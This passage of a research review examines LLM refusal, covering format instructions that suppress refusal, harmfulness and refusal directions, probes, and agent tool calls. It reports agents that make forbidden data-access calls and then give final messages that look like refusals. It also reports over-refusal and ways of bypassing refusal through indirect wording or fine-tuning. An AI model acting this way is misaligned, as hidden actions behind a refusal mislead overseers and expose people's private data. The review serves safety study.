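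Where the researchers measured the refusal signal also raises a problem for the explanation that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. They took these activations at layer 11, five tokens before the end of the prompt. Information in these models passes only to later layers and later tokens, so a letter that first becomes visible at layers 15 to 18 of the last token can't have lowered that signal. The model may start choosing before the lens can detect it, but it seems more likely that something in the prompt weakens refusal first, and the letter then faces little competition. The format instruction is the obvious candidate, but the published figures compare whole formats, so the options or the longer prompt might account for some of the drop. Researchers could test this by measuring the cosine for prompts that have options but no instruction.

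The measure worked much worse for Qwen. The cosines in both formats were close to zero, and there were only 67 refused questions to compare, so the paper treats the Qwen result as only suggestive.

A refusal direction may also track more than safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts and six models to compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as those about people who don't exist. The two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance with an accuracy of 80% to 86%, but one trained on refusals from ignorance detected safety refusals only slightly better than chance. Some of the refusal signal on a difficult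 open question could therefore mean "I don't know", and a list of options gives the model less reason to say that. This could account for part of the difference in cosines, but it can't be the main explanation for Llama's behaviour, because "I" still had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but not the instruction.

### Disabling the heads that promote letters

The remaining experiment was an attempt to restore refusal. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, some of these heads have to connect the right answer to its letter.

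Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located where a model chooses its answer letter by activation patching, which inserts activations saved from one run of a model into another run. They ran the same question twice with the correct answer under different letters, then patched one layer at a time to see where this changed the model's choice. One to three middle layers determined the letter, and later layers made it more probable. In Olmo 7B, a single attention head produced the effect at the most important layer. Llama 3.1 8B worked in much the same way. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) described "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, which seemed to rely partly on an option's position in the list and partly on its label.

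Epifantsev and colleagues ranked Llama's heads by how much each raised the combined scores of A, B, C and D. They disabled the top ten by setting their output to zero or replacing it with its average on open-ended questions. On questions that Llama usually refused in the open-ended format, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed little. The researchers call this direct evidence that choosing an answer competes with refusing.

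But they had picked these heads because they promote the four letters. Disabling them lowers the letters' scores, and every other token then gains probability automatically. An example shows how far this alone could go. Suppose the correct letter starts at 0.77, the wrong letters together at 0.21, "I" at 0.0075 and everything else at 0.0125. Now lower the score of each letter by 2 before the softmax and leave "I" alone. The letters' weights shrink by a factor of $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$, so the new probability of "I" is

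$$\frac{0.0075}{0.135\times 0.98+0.0075+0.0125}\approx 0.05$$

and the correct letter falls to about 0.68. The starting values for the wrong letters and for everything else are made up, but the outcome is close to the published one, although nothing in the example made refusal stronger. The random heads don't rule this out, because they didn't promote letters in the first place. A useful check would be to see whether "I" gained more than "The", the most common first word of Llama's open-ended answers. If both rose by the same factor, the experiment would show that letters compete with all other words, which is true of any token.

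Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why probabilities can mislead in such tests. The same change in a token's score may add one percentage point or 40, depending on the token's starting probability. They prefer to compare the scores of two tokens, and by that measure the effect was not small, since "I" became about eight times as likely relative to the correct letter. They also warn that the difference between two scores can grow because one rose or because the other fell, so researchers should check each score separately. Disabling heads may understate their importance, because other heads sometimes partly compensate.

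Even so, the experiment restored little refusal. Disabling ten heads raised "I" to only 0.05, while leaving out the format instruction raised it to 0.5. In Qwen, the letter barely weakened and refusal didn't return. Refusal also didn't return in Llama when the system prompt demanded a letter, the kind of prompt that had produced almost no refusals in the first place. The disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31, long after the refusal signal has dropped. They probably help produce the letter, but there is little reason to think they suppress refusal.

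A better test would patch activations from a prompt without the format instruction into the same prompt with it. If this restored refusal at some layer, that layer would show where the instruction acts. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment on Llama-2, an older model. The researchers asked it to complete factual statements truthfully in one word while forbidding a particular word. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000. Patching 35 of the model's 1,057 components reproduced the whole effect, but those components worked in quite different ways, and the researchers couldn't fully explain even one of the attention heads. A demand for one letter may also act through dozens of components. If so, disabling ten heads was unlikely to undo it.

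Researchers could also select attention heads by their effect on refusal rather than on the answer letter. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) does this in reasoning models and identifies a small number of heads whose output makes refusal less likely.

### How dangerous the questions are

These findings are less alarming than the benchmark's name makes them sound. To avoid helping anyone build a weapon, Li and colleagues chose WMDP questions about knowledge that leads up to or is close to dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. Many of the questions are academic. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) includes one about what a particular setting does in LibFuzzer, a program that tests software for bugs. A reader could more or less guess from the setting's name that it limits the length of a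 test input.

Some of Llama's open-ended refusals may therefore have been over-refusals, and answering a harmless question with a letter is not a safety failure. The cosines are consistent with this, since even in the open-ended format, the questions Llama mostly refused were only about a quarter of the way from the harmless reference prompts to the harmful ones. The study shows that a format instruction can override a refusal, but mostly for mild or borderline questions. It does not show whether the instruction would weaken a strong refusal signal as much, and these models might be more likely to keep refusing when a question is plainly dangerous.

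A model can also choose the correct letter without having the hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested three models on WMDP's biology questions, showing them only the answer options. The models chose the right option 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. A model may therefore be able to pick the answer from the wording of the options on nearly a third of the questions. This weakens the claim that Llama used knowledge it declines to state openly, but doesn't refute it, because most of the questions have no such shortcut.

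### What a multiple-choice score measures

Li and colleagues score WMDP by taking whichever of the four answer letters has the highest score and ignoring every other token. A model could give "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a probability of 99% and still receive full marks if the correct letter scored highest of the four. This scoring can never register a refusal, so the practical conclusion holds regardless of the internal evidence.

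A WMDP score is therefore evidence of what a model knows, not of what it would refuse. Two models could both score 65% even if one refuses every question in the open-ended format and the other refuses none. The score alone doesn't show whether a model's safety training has worked. Li and colleagues themselves say that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may lack the reasoning ability to use the knowledge.

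Weak refusal is an advantage when measuring knowledge, because if a model refused half the questions, its score would understate its knowledge. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the benchmark to measure knowledge. Meta's new coding model scored 63.6% on the cybersecurity questions, compared with 61.4% to 70.5% for three other open models. Meta combined this result with tests of practical hacking and concluded that releasing the model would add little risk beyond that of existing models. This is a reasonable use of the scores, especially for an open model, since anyone who downloads it can train away its refusals while keeping its knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports results on the chemistry questions, and states that the benchmark doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation.

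It would be a mistake to treat the same number as a measure of safeguards, although a low score can be reassuring when it reflects missing knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a 7B model to forget hazardous material, and its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. This loss of knowledge offers some protection even if the model never refuses, but it needs a different test from refusal.

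Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones. They also suggest a possible summary measure, the average difference in refusal-direction cosine between the two formats, but don't yet propose it as a standard. Since that cosine is barely detectable in Qwen, plain refusal rates in both formats would be more useful for now.

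## Whether the model still recognises harm when it does not refuse

A test that accepts only letters can't show whether a model registered the danger in a question. "Recognising harm" is also a loose phrase, because a model can respond to a harmful request in four different ways. It can represent the request as harmful, meaning that its activations differ consistently from those for harmless requests. It can say that the request is harmful when someone asks. It can refuse. And it can withhold the harmful content, with or without a refusal. These usually go together, but any two of them can come apart:

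- Representing and saying: Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added a refusal signal to a model's activations. The model then answered "No" when asked whether a dangerous request could cause harm, although nobody had removed its harm signal.
- Representing and refusing: one model that Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained on ordinary data complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Its activations still separated those requests from harmless ones.
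- Representing and withholding: the model that Li and colleagues trained to forget hazardous biology can't supply most of the dangerous answers, however it represents the questions.
- Saying and refusing: when Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested GPT-4o, it helped with 72.5% of the requests that it had identified as misconduct in a separate chat.
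- Saying and withholding: *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning, has a category for models that attach a warning to harmful information and give it anyway.
- Refusing and withholding: a reply can apologise and then help, or it can break down into repetition and help nobody. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts the apology followed by help as compliance, and the repetition as neither refusal nor compliance.

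### Two directions at two places in the prompt

The refusal direction became a standard tool after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* in 2024. They derived it by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and confirmed that it controlled refusal.

Many researchers then used this direction as a measure of harmfulness. But the harmful instructions were also the ones the model refused, so the direction could track either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by looking at different places in the prompt.

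A chat prompt doesn't end with the user's last word, because the markers of the chat template follow it. The model has the whole request in view both at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, obtain both directions from one formula, here without its final scaling to length one:

$$v_t=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h_t(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h_t(x)$$

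Here $D^+$ is a set of harmful prompts, $D^-$ is a set of harmless ones, and $h_t(x)$ stands for the activations at one layer and token $t$. The result is the harmfulness direction if $t$ is the last token of the instruction, and the refusal direction if $t$ is the last token of the template.

The names come from Zhao and colleagues' analysis of a model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests to other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1.

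Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and close to perpendicular in late layers. A measurement at a middle layer may therefore mix the two.

### A one-word test of recognition

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show what each direction encodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" test. They describe what a user wants to do, ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should then answer with a word of acceptance rather than refusal.

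| What the user wants | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Something dangerous | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a change in the judgement of harm would. The refusal direction produced the opposite answer to the same prompt, which is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction encodes something other than refusal.

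The researchers also conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, since the model still answers "No" about the cake. This inference is weaker because the refusal direction also produced "No" for the dangerous request, so it seems to promote the word "No" whatever the request. Its effect on the cake question is therefore little evidence of how the model judges harm. It also isn't clear that the direction represents a decision to decline, because a model that answers "No" here has answered the question.

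Reply inversion also forces a short output. The model may answer with only one of two words, so it can't reply "I cannot", but it still reports the harm correctly. A short format therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a model from recognising harm or reporting it, as long as one of the permitted answers means "harmful". But the question in reply inversion also directs the model's attention to harm. A multiple-choice exam question about an enzyme neither does this nor offers an answer that means "harmful".

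### Harmful requests that models answer

Zhao and colleagues found that prompts that get past refusal pushed the refusal signal below zero overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. They used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of known harmful or known harmless requests. Latent Guard was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to screen prompts. More recent detectors, such as the one in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), combine signals from several layers.

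Cao and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether models still recognise harmful requests when they refuse less. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions, code and mathematics problems, to produce 138 new versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original models' activations. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to every new version.

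They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average score and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. With the original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

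One of their examples is a request to Llama-3.1-8B for tools that collect email addresses from websites. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, fine-tuning raised this request's score from 0.84 to 0.90 at the end of the request. At the end of the template, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the fine-tuned model complied.

Models seem to recognise harm much less reliably when the wording of a request changes. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones in at least one of eight attempts. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. In 86% of these cases, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

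The harm signal was weaker for requests that Gemma answered than for those it refused, but it had not disappeared. Karne measured how far each request lay along the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on their wording, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5. For the 344 requests, the score fell by 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the one that Gemma answered. A rebuilt Latent Guard, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, caught 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 24% of those it answered.

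These results are compatible because the two studies changed different things. Cao and colleagues found that recognition survived when they trained the model further and kept the requests the same. Karne kept the model the same and found that recognition weakened when the requests were worded less explicitly. Requiring a one-letter answer also changes the prompt and not the model, as in Karne's experiment, but the wording of the dangerous question itself can stay exactly the same.

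### Reviving refusal in the middle of a reply

A model may also recognise harm after it has started to comply. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting an assistant header, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, can revive refusal. They used this finding to develop a method called Any-Depth Alignment. About every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

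With this method, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time at every depth tested. Claude Sonnet 4 still refused over 95% of requests after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, whereas without the method it refused far fewer after only 100 tokens. The method needs no further training, so the model must already have what it needs to refuse.

Asking the model about its own reply also restored refusal. After a 500-token harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests on four sets of harmful prompts. When the researchers asked it to judge whether its previous response was harmful, it refused between 95.0% and 99.2%. This question also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 14.0% to 20.6%.

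The return of refusal after a new header shows that the model can still recognise harm after it has passed the point where it would usually refuse. Whether it was recognising harm while it wrote is less clear. The header puts the model back at the start of a turn, where it was trained to refuse, and it now has several hundred tokens of harmful text to judge, so it may have recognised the harm only when the header appeared.

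Activations give mixed evidence on whether the model still recognises harm when it does not refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that as the reply grew longer, harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at an inserted header but harder to tell apart at the last token the model had written. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of a reply and found a clear harm signal, even for some prompts that hadn't registered as harmful before the reply began. Averaging may reveal a signal that is hard to see at any single token. Chua and colleagues also derived their harm direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it could partly reflect the topic of the text.

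Even when the header is reinserted, a model that recognises harm does not always refuse. The method worked less well on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, though a probe at the inserted header still identified nearly 100% of its harmful replies. Chua and colleagues try to make recognition lead to refusal by training models so that harmful requests and replies activate both directions together. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced average harmful compliance under several methods of bypassing refusal by a factor of 4.67.

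### Judging misconduct and helping with it

Meguimtsop and Acuna's study of scientific misconduct measured what models say rather than what their activations contain. It used 270 research scenarios, each with four requests for improper help and one legitimate request. The improper requests ranged from open fraud to what reads like ordinary editing, such as shortening a methods section so that it omits the use of synthetic images. Eight models judged whether each request would involve misconduct and responded to the requests in separate chats.

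| How openly the request states the misconduct | Identified as misconduct | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 98% | 85% |
| Most covert | 91% | 33% |

The models identified 92% of the improper requests as misconduct but refused 58%. They helped with 66% of the most covert requests that they had identified as misconduct. Failure to recognise misconduct therefore can't explain most of the help they gave. But the models also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, so part of the 92% reflects a tendency to say yes when asked about wrongdoing. The gap between recognition and refusal also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with only 5.9% of the improper requests it had identified.

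The researchers then changed one feature of a request at a time. When they turned an instruction to do something into a question about whether it would be acceptable, refusal rose from 52% to 88%. They tested this change with 32 rewritten prompts, each given to all eight models. Whichever feature they changed, the models recognised the rewritten prompts as misconduct more than 94% of the time.

The large rise shows that models express disapproval when asked whether an action is acceptable, but not necessarily that they become more willing to decline. A model given an instruction has to decline or help, while a model given the question can answer that the action isn't acceptable, which gives no improper help.

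A better test of whether models can act on what they recognise leaves the request unchanged. Meguimtsop and Acuna added an instruction telling the model to state whether the request would facilitate misconduct before responding. Refusal of improper requests rose from 58% to 87%, while false refusals of legitimate ones rose from 2% to 6%. On the most covert requests, DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate rose from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6% to 31.1%. Listing ten principles of responsible research and telling models not to help with violations worked almost as well overall (86%). Stating the judgement first can therefore help models act on what they recognise, but other instructions apparently can too.

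As the researchers note, none of this shows what the models recognised while they were helping, because the judgement and the help happened in separate chats. A person filling in a form absent-mindedly might miss a problem they would spot at once if someone asked about it.

### Information that the model may not use

Examining activations seems to avoid that problem, but a probe, like the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained, can find information that the model doesn't use. Cao and colleagues therefore make no causal claim about their probes. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence, because adding the harmfulness direction changed both the model's refusals and its stated judgements. But steering only shows that a model can respond to a strengthened signal, which doesn't establish how much the model relies on that signal in ordinary use.

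A probe may also detect something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes were over 98% accurate on requests from the datasets used to train them but often failed on new ones. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, nearly as good as the probes.

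The researchers then rewrote harmful requests to make them harmless but kept their grammar. One became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing and common words of the harmful requests in these datasets.

If a probe mostly detects phrasing, its continued success after fine-tuning shows only that the model still registers phrasing. Cao and colleagues checked for this with pairs of requests of equal length and with safe and unsafe prompts that use similar words, and the signal at the end of the request persisted. It was weaker on requests from other sources, where a probe with its usual threshold flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests at that position in the original models. On such requests, models with weakened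 refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request, compared with 46% at the end of the template. The difference between the two positions therefore seems real, but the almost perfect separation on familiar requests probably overstates how well the models represent harm in general.

An informal experiment on nine models raises a similar doubt about the refusal direction. The direction it used came from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". Each set of four test sentences contained a harmful and a harmless version of both a command and a statement. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement had about eight times as much effect on its score as whether it was harmful. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

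The experiment doesn't quite support the author's conclusion that the refusal direction tracks grammar and not danger. The author derived the direction from stock phrases and averaged over all the tokens of a sentence, so it may differ from one derived from a model's response to harmful requests. Several of the models were also small or had no safety training. The result does support the narrower point that a low score on a refusal direction isn't evidence that a model has missed the danger, and Zhao and colleagues would agree with that for a different reason.

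Karne's results suggest that what looks like a harm signal may partly measure how bluntly someone writes. Karne took the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt wording and added it to the activations of Qwen3Guard, a model that screens prompts. The share of indirect harmful requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. When the difference was computed only from harmless requests, the share still rose to 96%. Training can reduce this dependence on wording. After Karne fine-tuned the guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness, it caught 89% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%.

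### What remains unmeasured for one-letter answers

No published study appears to have measured the harmfulness direction when a model is told to answer with only a letter, so the claim that the model still recognises harm in that case is an inference from other settings. Epifantsev and colleagues measured only the refusal direction, which fell almost to the level of harmless prompts. They acknowledge that their analysis may miss what happens at other tokens.

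Some of the drop could be a loss of harm recognition and not only of refusal, because they measured it at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, next to the layer where Chua and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal most alike. They also measured it at the token that closes the user's message, immediately after the position where researchers usually measure harmfulness.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) provides the nearest direct evidence. David and Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them on datasets not used in training. After each prompt, they added an instruction to start the reply by assigning the input to a class. In one version the classes were "A" and "B", with no explanation of what the letters meant. They read the activations at the end of that instruction.

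Asking for a meaningless letter, A or B, didn't hide the difference between malicious and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a probe would score a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one was on average 3.6 percentage points higher with the A/B instruction than with no added instruction. But when the researchers set the probe to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught fewer malicious ones with the instruction than without it. They also don't claim that their probes measure true harmfulness. Sorting prompts into A and B also differs from answering them, because the model doesn't have to choose the right answer to a dangerous question.

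Some behavioural evidence also suggests that models can still recognise harm. When Chen and colleagues added a refusal to the answer options, some models chose it, so they evidently recognised that the question called for one. However, the new option may have made the harm easier to recognise, and the prompt asked for an explanation as well as a choice.

If the instruction to give a letter comes after the dangerous question, it can't change the activations at the end of the question, because information passes only to later tokens. Any harm signal there therefore survives, but it may not reach the last token of the template, where the model chooses its letter. If the instruction comes first, as it did in the experiments of Epifantsev and colleagues, it could weaken the signal even at the end of the question.

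Researchers could check both cases by measuring the signal along the harmfulness direction at the end of the question, after the options and at the end of the template, with and without the instruction. If the signal were strong at the end of the question and faded only later, a detector reading it at that point could block the request before the model answers with a letter.

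## When the output is an action and not a sentence

Developers can let a language model use tools, which are programs that do things like search a database, delete a file or transfer money. The prompt describes each tool. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each of its arguments. A call to look up a patient might contain the name "retrieve_patient_record", a patient number and the value "true" for an argument that sets whether to include protected health information. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which can then make another call or write to the user. People usually call a model that works this way an agent.

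A tool call has no natural place for "I cannot", and the model often makes the call before it writes anything to the user. But unless the developer forces a call, the model can write a refusal instead. Tool calls can therefore show whether a model fails to refuse even when it has room to.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) describe a mild example in *Mind the GAP*. An assistant for a drug trial receives a request for patient data that it should not hand over. It calls one tool that searches the trial's records and another that exports a document, both with forbidden arguments. It then tells the user in its final message that it must follow data protection protocols. Anyone who read only that message would think the assistant had refused, even though it had already run the search.

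### Forbidden calls behind a refusal

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models with invented data in six settings, including a school and a law firm. In each setting, the model had four or five tools and received seven requests it should refuse, most of them with a pretext such as an emergency or a claim of seniority. A neutral system prompt told the model to use its tools to help. A safety version also told it to check that each action was authorised, and a tool-encouraging version told it to always call the relevant tools first.

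Fixed rules flagged every forbidden call that a model attempted, even if other software then blocked it. A separate program searched the final message for refusal phrases. It counted the message as a refusal only if it revealed none of the personal data that the researchers had planted. They could then calculate

$$P(\text{forbidden call}\mid\text{refusal in the final message})$$

With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). That share was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. With the safety prompt, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, and the six models together still attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs that ended in a refusal.

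These percentages are easier to interpret next to the share of all runs in which each model attempted a forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

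With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 84% of all runs and in 79% of the runs that ended in a refusal. A refusal from GPT-5.2 was therefore almost no evidence that it hadn't attempted a forbidden call. Claude attempted one in 26% of all runs and in 7% of those that ended in a refusal, so its refusals were much more informative.

Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models attempted a forbidden call 76% to 89% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement. That may be too harsh, because a model that properly refuses one of these requests will often make no calls, so counting only runs with calls leaves out many successful refusals. But avoidance does seem to explain DeepSeek's odd result. It made no calls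 in 35% of runs when the prompt encouraged tool use, compared with 7% under the neutral prompt.

The rules also flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests. That is too few to change the results for most models, but DeepSeek's rate was 14.2%. In one of those runs, the user asked DeepSeek to check one setting, and it went on to request the whole configuration.

### Looking first and refusing afterwards

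Some of the forbidden calls may have been exploratory. A model might search the records, see what they contain and then decline to pass them on. Because refusal is scored from the final message, the scores can't distinguish such a model from one that refuses and acts anyway.

Cartagena and Teixeira doubt that the model was exploring in 167 of the 219 cases, because in those it made exactly one forbidden call and stopped. But a model that was exploring would also stop after one call if it found patient data and decided not to continue. Their stronger argument is that the call is itself a violation, whatever the model does next. That is clearly true of a payment or an export, but less clearly true of a search whose results nobody else sees.

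Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, provide evidence that exploration can't be the whole explanation. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches web pages, and asked them to open a page and use it for one of 296 harmful tasks. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before receiving the page, so the refusal can't have been a reaction to the page's contents.

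Many of these refusals were followed by a harmful answer. Mistral-Nemo-12B wrote a refusal with 46.6% of its calls, but 86.8% of its answers after receiving the page were harmful. Those shares add up to 133.4%, so the model must have done both in at least a third of cases.

The 33.6% is a share of calls, while GPT-5.2's 79.3% is a share of refusals, so the two figures are not comparable.

A model that doesn't make the call can still give a harmful reply. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but when it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time.

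### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how five open models handled 384 harmful requests in chat and with tools. The models refused 44% to 76% of the requests in chat. When given tools and a matching request, they made an unsafe call for 10% (Command-R-7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. A safety-focused system prompt lowered this share in every model, but Qwen's was still 39%. The scoring rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs as unsafe.

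In one example, a user asks Gemma-3-27B to quietly pull a patient's record without an access request. The model refuses, explains that this would violate privacy rules, and asks for a patient number so that it can use the tool properly. In the same turn, it calls the tool with a made-up patient number and requests protected health information.

However, the requests in the tool version also mentioned the tools explicitly, so the change in wording may account for some of the difference.

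Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the wording of each request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open models, with thinking turned off where possible. In one condition, the models could see the tools but were told to answer in ordinary English. This tests fairly directly whether models fail to refuse because they have no room for prose. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

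| Model | No tools | Tools visible, told to write prose | Told to make the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

All eight models refused less when tools were visible, and less still when the instructions required a tool call. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had little consistent effect.

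When tools were present, the researchers measured compliance by looking for calls to the relevant functions. The models counted as compliant in the middle column had therefore made a call even though they were told to write prose. They had room to refuse, so lack of room can't explain why they complied. But harmful prose without a call presumably didn't count as compliance, so these figures may understate how much refusal weakened.

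A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them when the models had tools. It scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time. But at the same harm score, the models refused less often with tools than without them, and the difference was greatest at the lowest scores. A low score was usually enough to produce a refusal in chat, but with tools the score had to be higher.

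Gupta and colleagues found that tools weakened the refusal signal in four of their five models. Restoring the signal to its level in chat removed 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model called no tool, which the researchers take as a sign that the signal controls whether a model acts rather than how safely it acts. Calling no tool is usually the right response to a harmful request. But in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, a push towards refusal strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

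### Whether refusal training in text carries over to calls

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model produces text and tool calls through partly separate pathways, so safety training on text only partly affects the calls. If the pathways were completely separate, teaching a model to refuse in text would leave its calls unchanged.

Nawal and colleagues tested this with their seven models. They fine-tuned each one on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools. The table shows the share of requests for which each model fetched the page after this training. The legitimate requests asked for a summary of the same pages, and before training the models had fetched those pages at least 95% of the time.

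| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Legitimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

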